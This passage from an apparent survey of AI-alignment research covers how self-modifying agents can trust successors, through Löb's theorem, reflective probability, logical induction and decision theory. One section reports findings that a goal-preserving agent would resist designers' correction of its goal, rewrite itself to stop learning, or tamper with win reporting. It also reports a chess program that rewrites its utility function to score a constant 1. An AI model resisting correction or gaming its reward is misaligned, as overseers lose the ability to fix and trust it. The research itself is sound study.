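This is trivially true, so the program accepts itself. Löb's theorem is no obstacle because the argument never uses the inference from "T proves that Y is good" to "Y is good". Someone who believes that T is sound can make that inference outside T, once for each handover, and conclude that every program in the sequence says yes to chocolate.

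Payor's definition resembles the loosened test C(b), but with "and" in place of "or". A schedule passed C(b) if it led to G *or* if T proved that it passed, and every schedule did. Under Payor's definition, a program that refuses chocolate is not good, whatever T proves about its successors. The method therefore suits goals that every agent has to meet during its own turn, such as keeping the tank cool. If only one agent has to press a button, the natural definition of "good" is "X presses, or T proves that the next agent is good". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every agent in an endless line is good, even if none of them presses.

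Payor's program accepts every successor that the stricter rule accepts, and it also accepts a program that uses the stricter rule. Programs built from different versions of the definition accept each other, because Löb's theorem makes those versions provably equivalent. But Payor's program rejects a program that acts on a proof that a proof exists. To accept that program, T would have to infer that there is a proof that Y is good from the fact that the existence of such a proof is provable, which requires a reflection axiom. Payor calls the method brittle because it depends on the successor searching for proofs at exactly the right point. He credits the idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier. On his website, he describes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions.

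### Agents that do not always know what they know

Löb's theorem requires a self-referring sentence and the three derivability conditions. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) looks for logics of knowledge and belief in which one of these requirements fails. Several standard logics include the third condition, D3, for knowledge. It is written Kφ → KKφ and means that if the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. These logics also assume that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent can form self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem then implies that it knows every sentence, including false ones.

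Ahrenbach gives up D3 for both knowledge and belief. His agents have these properties:

- **Truth.** Whatever the agent knows is true.
- **Belief from knowledge.** Whatever the agent knows, it also believes.
- **Consistency.** The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation.
- **Logical competence.** The agent knows every theorem of the logic, and its knowledge and beliefs include whatever follows from them by a known or believed conditional.
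- **Evidence.** The agent believes φ only if it does not also believe that it fails to know φ.

A second logic weakens the evidence condition, so that the agent believes φ only if it does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger condition, that the agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because this condition and the other properties would together bring back D3 for belief.

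Giving up D3 is not enough if the agent can form self-referring sentences about its knowledge. The sentence "the agent does not know this sentence" leads to a contradiction, by the same argument that ruled out a full set of reflection axioms even for standards of proof that violate D2 or D3. Here the argument requires only that what the agent knows is true and that the agent knows theorems. Logicians have long known of such problems. *Languages with Self-Reference II* (1988) reports that Montague and Thomason showed that some plausible formalizations of knowledge and belief are inconsistent.

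Ahrenbach's logics are consistent without such sentences, but he objects to the standard logics because human-like agents can form such sentences. An agent that can form them would have to give up another property of knowledge. This particular argument does not apply to belief, because beliefs need not be true.

The logics also help little with delegation, which Ahrenbach does not discuss. Setting the contradiction aside, suppose the new controller adopts a schedule only if it *knows* that the schedule leads to G. The old controller can then conclude that every schedule the new one adopts is safe, because whatever is known is true. This inference does not depend on either controller knowing what it knows. But the old controller can tell from the new one's program only that it acts on proofs, and counting those proofs as knowledge still requires a reflection axiom.

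If the new controller acts on beliefs, the evidence condition guarantees only that it does not believe itself ignorant, so it may still be wrong about the tank. The builders also cannot remove D3 from a controller that uses PA, because PA proves D3 for its own provability predicate. Ahrenbach presents his logics as a complement to work on agents that reason by proof, and as models of agents that resemble people.

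### Reflection in a working proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a reflection principle in the proof assistant HOL4. They distinguish outer HOL, the logic in which the user works, from inner HOL, a formal description of the same logic inside outer HOL. For a given sentence φ, they want to prove in outer HOL that if φ is provable in inner HOL, then φ is true.

Kumar and others had already shown in HOL that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, where a model gives each symbol a meaning. Fallenstein and Kumar added a program that constructs a model in which the inner copy of φ means the same as φ itself. The program starts with the smallest parts of φ and works upward, proving at each step that the inner and outer meanings agree. If inner HOL proves the inner copy of φ, that copy is true in this model, so φ itself is true. The program has about 1,800 lines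 of code, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proof scripts.

Fallenstein and Kumar assume a large cardinal to guarantee that such a model exists, but this assumption is available only in outer HOL. Trusting proofs that use one large cardinal requires assuming two in outer HOL, one larger than the other. Trusting proofs that use two requires three, and so on. The user again has a finite number of levels.

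Model polymorphism avoids choosing the number of levels in advance by making it a variable. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let LC(t) mean that there are t large cardinals, each larger than the one before. The system installs version v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL of

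for every t: LC(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves this sentence, then

for every t: LC(t+1) → Safe(t, v).

The conclusion needs one more large cardinal than the proof assumed. Suppose the builders have checked everything the first version does except how it replaces itself. To show that this version is safe for t+1 updates, they assume LC(t+1). Every version it can install is then safe for t updates, and installing that version is the one remaining update. The first version therefore meets the condition it imposes on its successors, and a later version can reuse the argument.

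This condition leaves successors much freedom because an update may change any part of the system, including the replacement mechanism and the proof checker. Fallenstein and Kumar compare their method with Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that an extensible version of HOL could instead require a proof that the new checker is sound, which would allow the new checker to prove more than the old one.

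Someone still has to accept LC(t) for every t. If we assume ZFC and a Mahlo cardinal, we can construct a model in which all these assumptions hold. That is a much stronger assumption, but set theorists use it fairly often.

The implementation also exposed difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which allows one definition to apply to many types of object. HOL represents the large cardinal by a variable type. The method cannot handle a sentence that mentions this same type, because it would require the type to be smaller than itself. A constant such as "the empty list" also has a separate version for each type, and the program must distinguish these versions when it builds the model.

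Fallenstein and Kumar did not verify an actual operating system. In their theorem, Safe can stand for almost any relation between a number and a version, and builders would still have to prove that it holds for their particular program. Fallenstein and Kumar left a self-modifying system to future work. MIRI announced that the next goal was to use HOL proof assistants to develop toy models of agents that reason by model polymorphism.

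## Trust in successors as a matter of probability

An engineer deciding whether to install the new controller would probably ask how likely the tank is to stay cool, rather than insist on a proof. A controller that reasons with probabilities can likewise hand over the valve if the probability of G after a handover is high enough, say 0.999. It then needs a reason to believe that the conclusions the new controller rates as probable are usually true, instead of an axiom that all of the new controller's conclusions are true.

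If the new controller assigns probabilities the same way the old one does, the old one has to reason about its own probabilities. Researchers therefore first asked whether an agent can do this without contradicting itself.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

In 1936, Alfred Tarski published a theorem that a language that can express arithmetic cannot contain a predicate for its own truths, because it could then express a version of "this sentence is false". In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities an agent gives to its sentences, even sentences that use the symbol. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

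Pr(φ) is the probability that the agent assigns to φ, and pr(φ) is the symbol for this number in the agent's own language. The agent's probabilities are coherent if they come from weights on the possible worlds where the axioms of T hold. The weights add up to 1, and Pr(φ) is the total weight of the worlds where φ is true.

Coherence alone does not make pr match Pr. As *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* points out, a coherent agent could give φ probability 1 and also be certain that it does not. The reflection principle rules this out. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

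If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < pr(φ) < b) = 1.

An agent that gives φ probability 0.7 is therefore certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The principle does not make the agent certain that this probability is exactly 0.7.

This small gap prevents the usual paradox. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence Q that amounts to "my probability is below one half", so T proves Q ↔ pr(Q) < 1/2. There are three cases:

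- **Pr(Q) is below 1/2, say 0.4.** The agent is certain that pr(Q) lies between 0.3 and 0.5. It is then certain of Q, so Pr(Q) is 1, which is a contradiction.
- **Pr(Q) is above 1/2, say 0.6.** The agent is certain that pr(Q) is above 1/2. It is then certain that Q is false, so Pr(Q) is 0, which is also a contradiction.
- **Pr(Q) is exactly 1/2.** Every open interval around 1/2 includes numbers on both sides of it. The agent is certain that pr(Q) is extremely close to 1/2, but gives only probability 1/2 to its being slightly below. Since "slightly below" is what Q asserts, this agrees with Pr(Q) = 1/2.

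With closed intervals, the third case would fail too, because the agent would be certain that pr(Q) is at least 1/2 and therefore that Q is false.

### Why such probabilities exist but no program computes them

Christiano and his coauthors proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle. The proof starts with any coherent assignment Pr′ and lists every true statement of the form "Pr′(φ) lies strictly between a and b". It then replaces Pr′ with the symbol pr in these statements and collects all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on the list. The collection has at least one member, because a possible world can interpret pr as Pr′. Most of the assignments in it differ from Pr′, so the statements they give probability 1 are true of Pr′ but may be false of them. The proof therefore needs an assignment that belongs to the collection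 built from it.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, guarantees a fixed point under conditions that hold here. If two assignments give probability 1 to every statement on the list, so does any mixture of them, which makes each collection convex. The collections must also vary with Pr′ in a suitably continuous way, which again depends on the intervals being open. If a sequence of assignments approaches Pr′, and Pr′(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then the later members of the sequence also give φ a probability between a and b. With closed intervals, those probabilities could approach an endpoint from outside without ever entering the interval.

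The proof gives no method for calculating the probabilities, and none exists. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* notes that no computable distribution is coherent for first-order logic. To see why, suppose that T contains PA and that a program could calculate every Pr(φ) to within 1/4. Let K be the sentence "the program, given K, prints a number below 1/2". The program stops, so PA can prove what it prints. If it prints a number below 1/2, PA proves K, so Pr(K) is 1. If it prints anything else, PA refutes K, so Pr(K) is 0. Either way, the program is wrong by at least 1/2.

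Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a coherent agent gives probability 1 to the correct output of every computation that finishes. This is a problem because a coherent controller would be as omniscient as the textbook agent that the Vingean principle was meant to replace.

### What the agent cannot believe about itself

The reflection principle applies to one sentence at a time, but to hand over the valve, the old controller needs a general statement about all the schedules the new one might adopt. The *Walkthrough* reports that an agent certain of the reflection principle in general form runs into a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* gives the stronger result that an agent that satisfies the principle cannot assign any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent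 and also satisfies a version of the principle stated in its own language. A weaker condition, called expectation reflection, avoids this problem. It concerns expected values, and according to *We prove the existence of a probability distribution over a theory T*, an agent can satisfy it and be certain that it does.

The agent also has the strange belief that there are nonstandard numbers, which include "whole numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. Let R be the sentence "my probability is below 1". If Pr(R) were below 1, the agent would be certain that pr(R) is below 1, which is R itself, so Pr(R) would be 1. Therefore Pr(R) is 1. By reflection, the agent is certain that pr(R) is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. Because it is also certain of R, it is certain that pr(R) is below 1. No ordinary number is below 1 and above everything in that list, so the agent is certain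 that pr(R) is nonstandard.

*reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent agent that satisfies the reflection principle has this belief. The proof uses countable additivity, which implies that an agent certain of each sentence in an infinite list is certain of all of them together. The post also constructs probabilities without countable additivity that satisfy a version of the principle and keep to the ordinary numbers, but an agent with these probabilities would be certain of every true sentence of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that in a framework by the logicians Gaifman and Snir, which keeps to the ordinary numbers by fixing the meaning of the arithmetical symbols, no formula of arithmetic can define the full probability function.

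### The unpressed button again

Endless delay has a similar source. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if each theory in an endless series proves the next one sound, all of the theories hold only in worlds with nonstandard numbers. In such a world, "someone presses the button" can be true because the press happens at a step that counting through the ordinary numbers never reaches. An agent that expects nonstandard numbers can therefore be certain that the button will be pressed even though no actual agent presses it.

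*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that Christiano's logic fails the procrastination paradox. The post works through the problem using a closely related idea, a reflective oracle, which is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult it. Let x<sub>n</sub> be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent n or a later agent presses the button. Agent n has to press if x<sub>n+1</sub> is below 1, and may press or not if x<sub>n+1</sub> is 1.

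1. Suppose that x<sub>n</sub> is below 1. A press by agent n+1 or later is also a press by agent n or later, so x<sub>n+1</sub> is below 1 too.
2. Agent n then has to press, which makes x<sub>n</sub> equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so every x<sub>n</sub> is 1.
3. Since every x<sub>n</sub> is 1, no agent has to press. The oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever does.

The post reports Fallenstein's suggestion to restrict the agents to goals for which very late actions make little difference. This may rule out some reasonable goals, because someone with a permitted goal would have to regard a flourishing civilization that dies out after some finite time as almost as good as one that lasts forever.

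### What Armstrong proved

Stuart Armstrong asked in 2013 whether Löb's theorem still holds if "has high probability" replaces "is provable". He assumed versions of the derivability conditions that allow small errors. For example, his version of D3 implies that if φ has probability at least 0.96, the agent is nearly certain that φ has probability at least 0.95. The gap between the two probabilities can be any positive number.

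Suppose the agent can prove "if φ has probability at least 0.9, then φ". As in Löb's proof, take a sentence L equivalent to "if L has probability at least 0.95, then φ".

1. If L has probability at least 0.96, the agent is nearly certain that L has probability at least 0.95.
2. Then φ has a probability of at least almost 0.96. This is above 0.9, so φ is true.
3. The agent has now proved "if L has probability at least 0.96, then φ".
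4. To prove L, it would need the same statement with 0.95 in place of 0.96.

A smaller loss narrows the gap but never closes it, so Löb's argument stops at step 3.

This alone would not rule out a different proof of the theorem, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample. The agent proves that 0 and 1 are different. If it also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can show that "0 = 1" has a probability below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent would also prove 0 = 1.

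Armstrong concluded that an agent that knows this rule about negations cannot have D3 without loss. This follows from Gödel's second theorem, since the rule lets the agent prove that it does not believe a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) similarly shows that a basic theory of probability becomes inconsistent if we add the principle that whoever is certain of φ is certain of being certain of it.

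Armstrong's argument does not let an agent adopt *every* sentence of the form "if φ has probability at least 0.9, then φ". The sentence "my probability is below 0.9" would then lead to a contradiction, by the same argument that ruled out a full set of reflection axioms for other standards of proof. The agent shouldn't want all these axioms anyway, since a sentence with probability 0.9 is sometimes false. Armstrong thought that identical agents could trust each other up to an arbitrarily small error, but they would need a system of probabilities they can compute.

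Later authors have mostly used the result to say that the obstacle is absent. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* counts this as an advantage for agents that want to trust themselves, but notes that some results on cooperation do not carry over directly to probabilities. Those results need Löb's theorem because they concern programs that cooperate after proving that their partners will. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about Christiano's system, warned that the obstacle would remain unresolved until someone had a computable version and had worked through a self-modifying agent that uses it. Twelve years later, Demski and colleagues suggested that Christiano's framework could handle the self-referring expectations in their theorems, but added that it is not computationally feasible.

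### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

A computable agent cannot avoid logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not yet computed. For example, nobody can compute the 10^100th decimal digit of π, and a sensible probability that it is 7 is 0.1. Scott Garrabrant and others described a way to compute such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016).

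The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. On each day n, a program announces prices between 0 and 1 for a growing list of sentences. A share in a sentence φ pays 1 if φ is true. A theorem prover for the theory T publishes more and more theorems over time. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares, and each must choose its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

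The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main theorem, which is that for any theorem prover of this kind, some program produces such prices.

The time limit is essential. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who violates them a set of bets that is certain to lose that person money. Demski and colleagues point out that this bookmaker can use every logical consequence of what the bettor believes. Any agent that has not finished its calculations would lose to such an opponent. A logical inductor only has to avoid losing to opponents that can find their bets quickly.

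A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit every time from the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 1/2" by buying at every price below 1/2 and selling at every other price. If its orders have to change gradually, there is a price near 1/2 at which it gains little or nothing, and the inductor's prices for such sentences approach 1/2. Continuity serves the same purpose here as the open intervals in Christiano's principle.

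In the limit, the prices are coherent. The price of every theorem approaches 1, the price of every refutable sentence approaches 0, and the prices of two sentences that exclude each other add up to the price of "one or the other". This is consistent with the proof that no program computes coherent probabilities, because a program can compute the prices for any given day, but in general no program can compute how far they are from their limits.

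The old controller could not rule out that its successor would find a contradiction in T, and logical inductors also avoid part of this difficulty. Suppose T is sound, and consider the sentences "T has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than f(n) symbols", where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. The price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 1, because T can prove each of these sentences and a trader could profit by buying them if the market kept their prices low. The price of the unlimited statement "T is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit. An inductor can therefore be almost sure that a successor will not find a contradiction in any proof of a practical length, without being certain that none exists.

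### Deferring to a later estimate

*Logical Induction* includes a theorem on self-trust. Let Pr<sub>n</sub> be the prices on day n, let m be a later day, and let p be a number between 0 and 1. Apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows,

Pr<sub>n</sub>(φ and Pr<sub>m</sub>(φ) > p) ≥ p × Pr<sub>n</sub>(Pr<sub>m</sub>(φ) > p).

If the inductor assumes that its later price for φ will be above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least about p. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold, so a later price only slightly above p counts in part. A companion theorem about averages implies that today's price is close to the price the inductor expects to have later.

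Suppose φ states that a certain schedule would keep the tank cool, and the old controller has not finished its heat calculation. It gives probability 0.6 to the calculation ending with an estimate of 0.95 for φ, and probability 0.4 to an estimate of 0.2. Its estimate today should then be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65. If the price were 0.5, a trader could buy now and expect to sell later for 0.65 on average. A single purchase might lose money, but if the same pricing error occurred on many similar sentences, the trader's gains would grow without limit. With p = 0.9, the self-trust theorem requires a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 that φ is true and the later estimate is above 0.9, and in this example that probability is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

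The controller can use this to decide whether to leave the choice to its later self. Suppose the fallback keeps the tank cool with probability 0.75, whatever the calculation shows. If the controller has to choose today, it takes the fallback, since 0.75 is higher than the schedule's 0.65. Its later self would use the schedule if the estimate came out at 0.95, and the fallback otherwise. Waiting therefore raises the chance of success to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87, so the controller should wait. It trusts its later choice without knowing what that choice will be, as the Vingean principle requires.

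The guarantee holds only in the limit, and there is no general way to tell when the error is small enough for a particular handover. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also applies only to later beliefs of the same inductor. If the new controller runs a different program, the old one would need other grounds for trusting it, such as its track record, which Christiano regards as ordinary evidence.

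### Eisenstat's result on trusting later choices

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still doubt its later choices. Sam Eisenstat proved a restricted tiling result about choices. In his model, an agent picks 0 or 1 at each turn, which could mean closing or opening the valve. A computable formula assigns the infinite sequence of choices a utility between 0 and 1. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of picking each option now and acting as usual afterwards, then picks the one with the higher estimate.

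The formula is continuous, so very late choices hardly affect the utility. Fallenstein suggested the same kind of restriction for the button problem, but here it would make the result trivial, because all plans for later turns would look almost equally good. Eisenstat therefore rescales the utility at each turn so that the remaining choices still affect it noticeably.

The agent compares its usual behavior with a rival program B, which must compute its choices quickly and cannot observe the tank or the agent's prices. B could be a timetable that opens the valve on every other turn. The theorem states that, for a fixed window of c turns, the agent expects its usual behavior to do at least as well as following B throughout the window and then returning to normal, up to an error that vanishes in the limit.

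The theorem requires the agent's estimate for "I choose as I usually do" to approach its estimate for the specific option it would pick. This must hold given any record of past choices that matches what the agent actually did, except possibly in the last few choices, within the same fixed window. For example, if the agent's best option is worth 0.7, its estimate for choosing as usual must approach 0.7, even after B has controlled the valve for several turns. There must also be a quickly computable bound on how fast the two estimates approach each other.

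For a single turn, the result follows directly from the condition, because the agent picks the option with the higher estimate. The proof extends the result one turn at a time. The step from two turns to three, for example, starts by assuming that the agent rates its usual behavior at least as high as two turns of the timetable.

1. Consider the plan "follow the timetable for two turns, then act as usual". Today's estimate for this plan is close to the estimate that the agent expects to make after those two turns.
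2. At that later point, the window condition applies. Acting as usual is worth about as much as the specific option that the agent would then pick.
3. The agent picks the option with the higher estimate, so this option is at least as good as the timetable's third choice.
4. Today, the agent therefore expects two turns of the timetable to be at least as good as three.
5. It already rates its usual behavior at least as high as two turns, so it also rates it at least as high as three.

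One technical step in the published proof, about comparing future estimates, is not checked fully rigorously. The assumptions matter more, because each excludes something a real handover might involve.

The window condition can fail in a hostile environment. Suppose the environment simulates the agent and gives a utility of 0 for the option the agent picks and 1 for the other. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I choose". But if it cannot predict its own choice and gives each option probability 1/2, it expects 1/2 from each option separately. The two estimates never converge, so the agent has a reason to change itself. The condition can also fail in a harmless environment, because an inductor learns little about situations that its own behavior never produces, such as a tank that has been run on a timetable.

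The window cannot simply grow with time. A window of ten turns can require up to 1,024 of these estimates to settle, and each one settles only in the limit. If the t-th estimate needs 2^t turns to settle and the agent adds one estimate every turn, only nine will have settled after 1,000 turns. The agent may then be confident that a long plan would work if followed to the end, yet doubt that it will make the right choice at every step.

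The traders must also be able to read the record of past choices. Otherwise, they may never find the sentences that describe the agent's actual situation. If the agent explicitly remembers only its last ten choices, the result holds only about ten turns ahead. An agent that expects its later self to forget something relevant has less reason to defer to it.

Because a formula gives the utility of every sequence of choices, the agent can work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. If the agent instead estimated utility by conditioning on making a particular long series of choices, it would have to divide by the probability of that series. If that probability were 0.001, an error of 0.0005 before the division would shift the estimate by 0.5, half of the whole scale. However, the formula cannot represent environments that respond to predictions of the agent's choices, and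 tiling theorems for UDT deal with decision problems of that kind.

The restriction on B is the most serious for delegation. If B read the thermometer, or if its choices depended on the inductor's future prices, the agent could not replace "what B does" with a list of specific choices, and the proof would fail. So the theorem compares the agent only with rivals whose behavior it can work out in advance, but the new controller is worth building because the old one cannot work out the new one's choices beforehand. B also takes control only for a limited time. If the agent permanently rewrote itself as B, it would never return to its usual behavior and would have no chance to learn from experience whether the change was a mistake.

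## When a decision theory recommends keeping itself

Eisenstat's theorem compares an agent's usual behavior with other plans for the next few turns. An agent that can rewrite itself may also ask whether to keep making decisions the way it does now. A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions, and replacing that rule is itself an action, so the theory applies to that choice too. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if it does not recommend replacing itself.

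Demski and colleagues treat this as a question of trust. They divide an agent into moments that each make one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify it. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications. The two moments need not belong to the same agent, so the definition also covers a person who relies on an AI system, or an AI system that leaves its overseers free to change it.

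Abram Demski's call for research partners, *Seeking Collaborators*, describes tiling as a severe requirement that eliminates many decision theories that otherwise look good. But meeting the requirement is little evidence that a decision theory is good, because a controller with the rule "hold the valve at setting 5 and never change this rule" also recommends keeping itself.

### Why causal decision theory recommends its own replacement

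In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts two boxes in front of an agent. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by what it would cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes when the agent chooses, so taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains. CDT therefore recommends taking both, and an agent that follows it almost always leaves with $1,000.

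Now suppose that the predictor reads the agent's program at noon, and that the agent can rewrite the program at eleven, in time to affect the prediction. The agent can expect $1,000 if it keeps CDT and $1,000,000 if it rewrites itself to take only the closed box. CDT recommends the rewrite, so it is not reflectively consistent.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows the same failure without a predictor. An agent will be copied exactly and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. CDT holds p fixed, because neither agent's choice causes the other's. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so both agents defect and get 1. Before the copying, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes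 the agent cooperate, since the copy will inherit it and both will get 2. After the copying, CDT advises against the same rewrite. The agent's preferences have not changed, but rewriting itself can no longer affect what the copy does.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a self-modifying agent would only partly repair this fault on its own. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t would adopt a rule that handles predictions made from its program after t but still treats earlier predictions as beyond its influence.

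In their example, a blackmailer obtained the agent's original program long ago and can release a virus that costs both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer will release it only if confident that the agent will pay, and the agent can still rewrite itself before the blackmailer decides. An agent that reliably refused to pay would be safe. But the blackmailer predicts the agent's behavior from the old program, and CDT treats what that program does as independent of any rewrite the agent makes now. If the agent is certain that the old program would not adopt a policy of refusal, it expects the virus whatever it does, and refusing would cost it $150 million instead of $100 million. It would therefore pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it.

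Many philosophers who defend CDT accept its advice in these cases. They hold that defecting against a copy is rational because it gives a better outcome whatever the copy does, and that an agent can have good reason to wish it were less rational. Even if they are right, CDT is not stable, because a CDT agent that sees a Newcomb-like problem coming and can rewrite itself in time will stop using CDT.

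### Keeping a goal and keeping a decision rule

The agent that rewrites itself at eleven replaces its decision rule to better serve its goal, which is still to get money. Other researchers have studied when an agent would keep its goal. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would normally protect its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them.

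Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether an agent chooses to keep its policy or utility function depends on how it evaluates the future. At every step, the agent in their model chooses an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, and a utility function scores histories. They compared three kinds of agent.

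| Agent | Which goal does it use to judge the future? | Which policy does it expect to be in charge later? | What does it do with the power to change itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present policy | Adopts a goal that everything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Is indifferent, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

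Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent with a chess program that earns a reward for winning. A bug in its text interface lets the program replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, a permanent score of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible value. The program makes the change, so it has no further reason to play good chess. A realistic agent would not make the change, because it judges outcomes by its present goal and would expect its changed self to win fewer games.

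The ignorant agent also uses its present goal, but it overlooks that a new policy will determine its later actions. So it values a plan that includes a disastrous rewrite the same as one that does not.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original goal. Suppose the agent considered a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so the bad action lowers the new policy's expected utility below that of the old one, and an optimal agent would not choose it. The result covers only the histories that the agent's own actions can lead to, so the new policy might still behave badly in situations that never arise.

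*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases expected utility. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their result also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

Many practical learning systems do not meet the requirements. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that model-free agents, which learn which actions lead to reward without modelling the world, do not evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Agents that use Q-learning, a common method of learning from rewards, do not predict how a modification would affect their later policy. A learned reward function might itself reward modification.

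A realistic agent must also be able to work out exactly how good its replacement would be. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to agents with bounded rationality, which can misjudge their replacements. Small errors can add up: if each agent in a line overrates its replacement by 0.01, a hundred replacements could lose a full unit of utility, even though no agent expected a loss.

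Goal preservation is also not always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If the designers wanted it to learn its goal gradually, it might rewrite itself to stop learning. It might also remove any routine that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports whether it has won.

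The theorem assumes that what an agent observes never depends on how the agent has modified itself, so it does not settle whether an agent would keep its decision rule. The assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor reads the agent's program and fills the boxes accordingly.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An agent that follows UDT does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it made any observations. If this works as intended, the agent does not need to bind its later self.

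Demski and colleagues explain the idea with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10. CDT therefore recommends refusing, and so does evidential decision theory (EDT), which evaluates an action by the outcomes the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Before the flip, an agent using either theory would choose to commit itself to paying, while a UDT agent pays without needing a commitment.

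Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, makes one choice at a time. For each observation o, it picks the action a that maximizes

E(utility | "my policy takes action a at o").

The expectation uses the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before any observation. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once, by maximizing

E(utility | "my policy is π").

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent remembers the payoffs throughout, which are $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise.

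Let q be the probability that the agent assigns to its other press being red, regardless of what it presses now. Pressing red is then worth 5q dollars and pressing green 10(1 − q) dollars, so red is better if q > 2/3. With q = 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green $2. An agent that expects to press red in the other round therefore has a reason to press red now, and it may press red in both rounds. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and presses green both times, because two greens pay the most, $10.

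The failure occurs only because the agent can tell the rounds apart. If they looked identical, UDT 1.0 would make a single choice for both and press green.

Suppose the first round also offers a third option, in which the agent presses green and rewires itself to press green in the second round. The UDT 1.0 agent values this option at $10 and red at $4, so it rewires itself. UDT 1.0 is therefore not reflectively consistent in every problem, and any theorem establishing its reflective consistency has to exclude cases like this one.

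### Effective policies and fair problems

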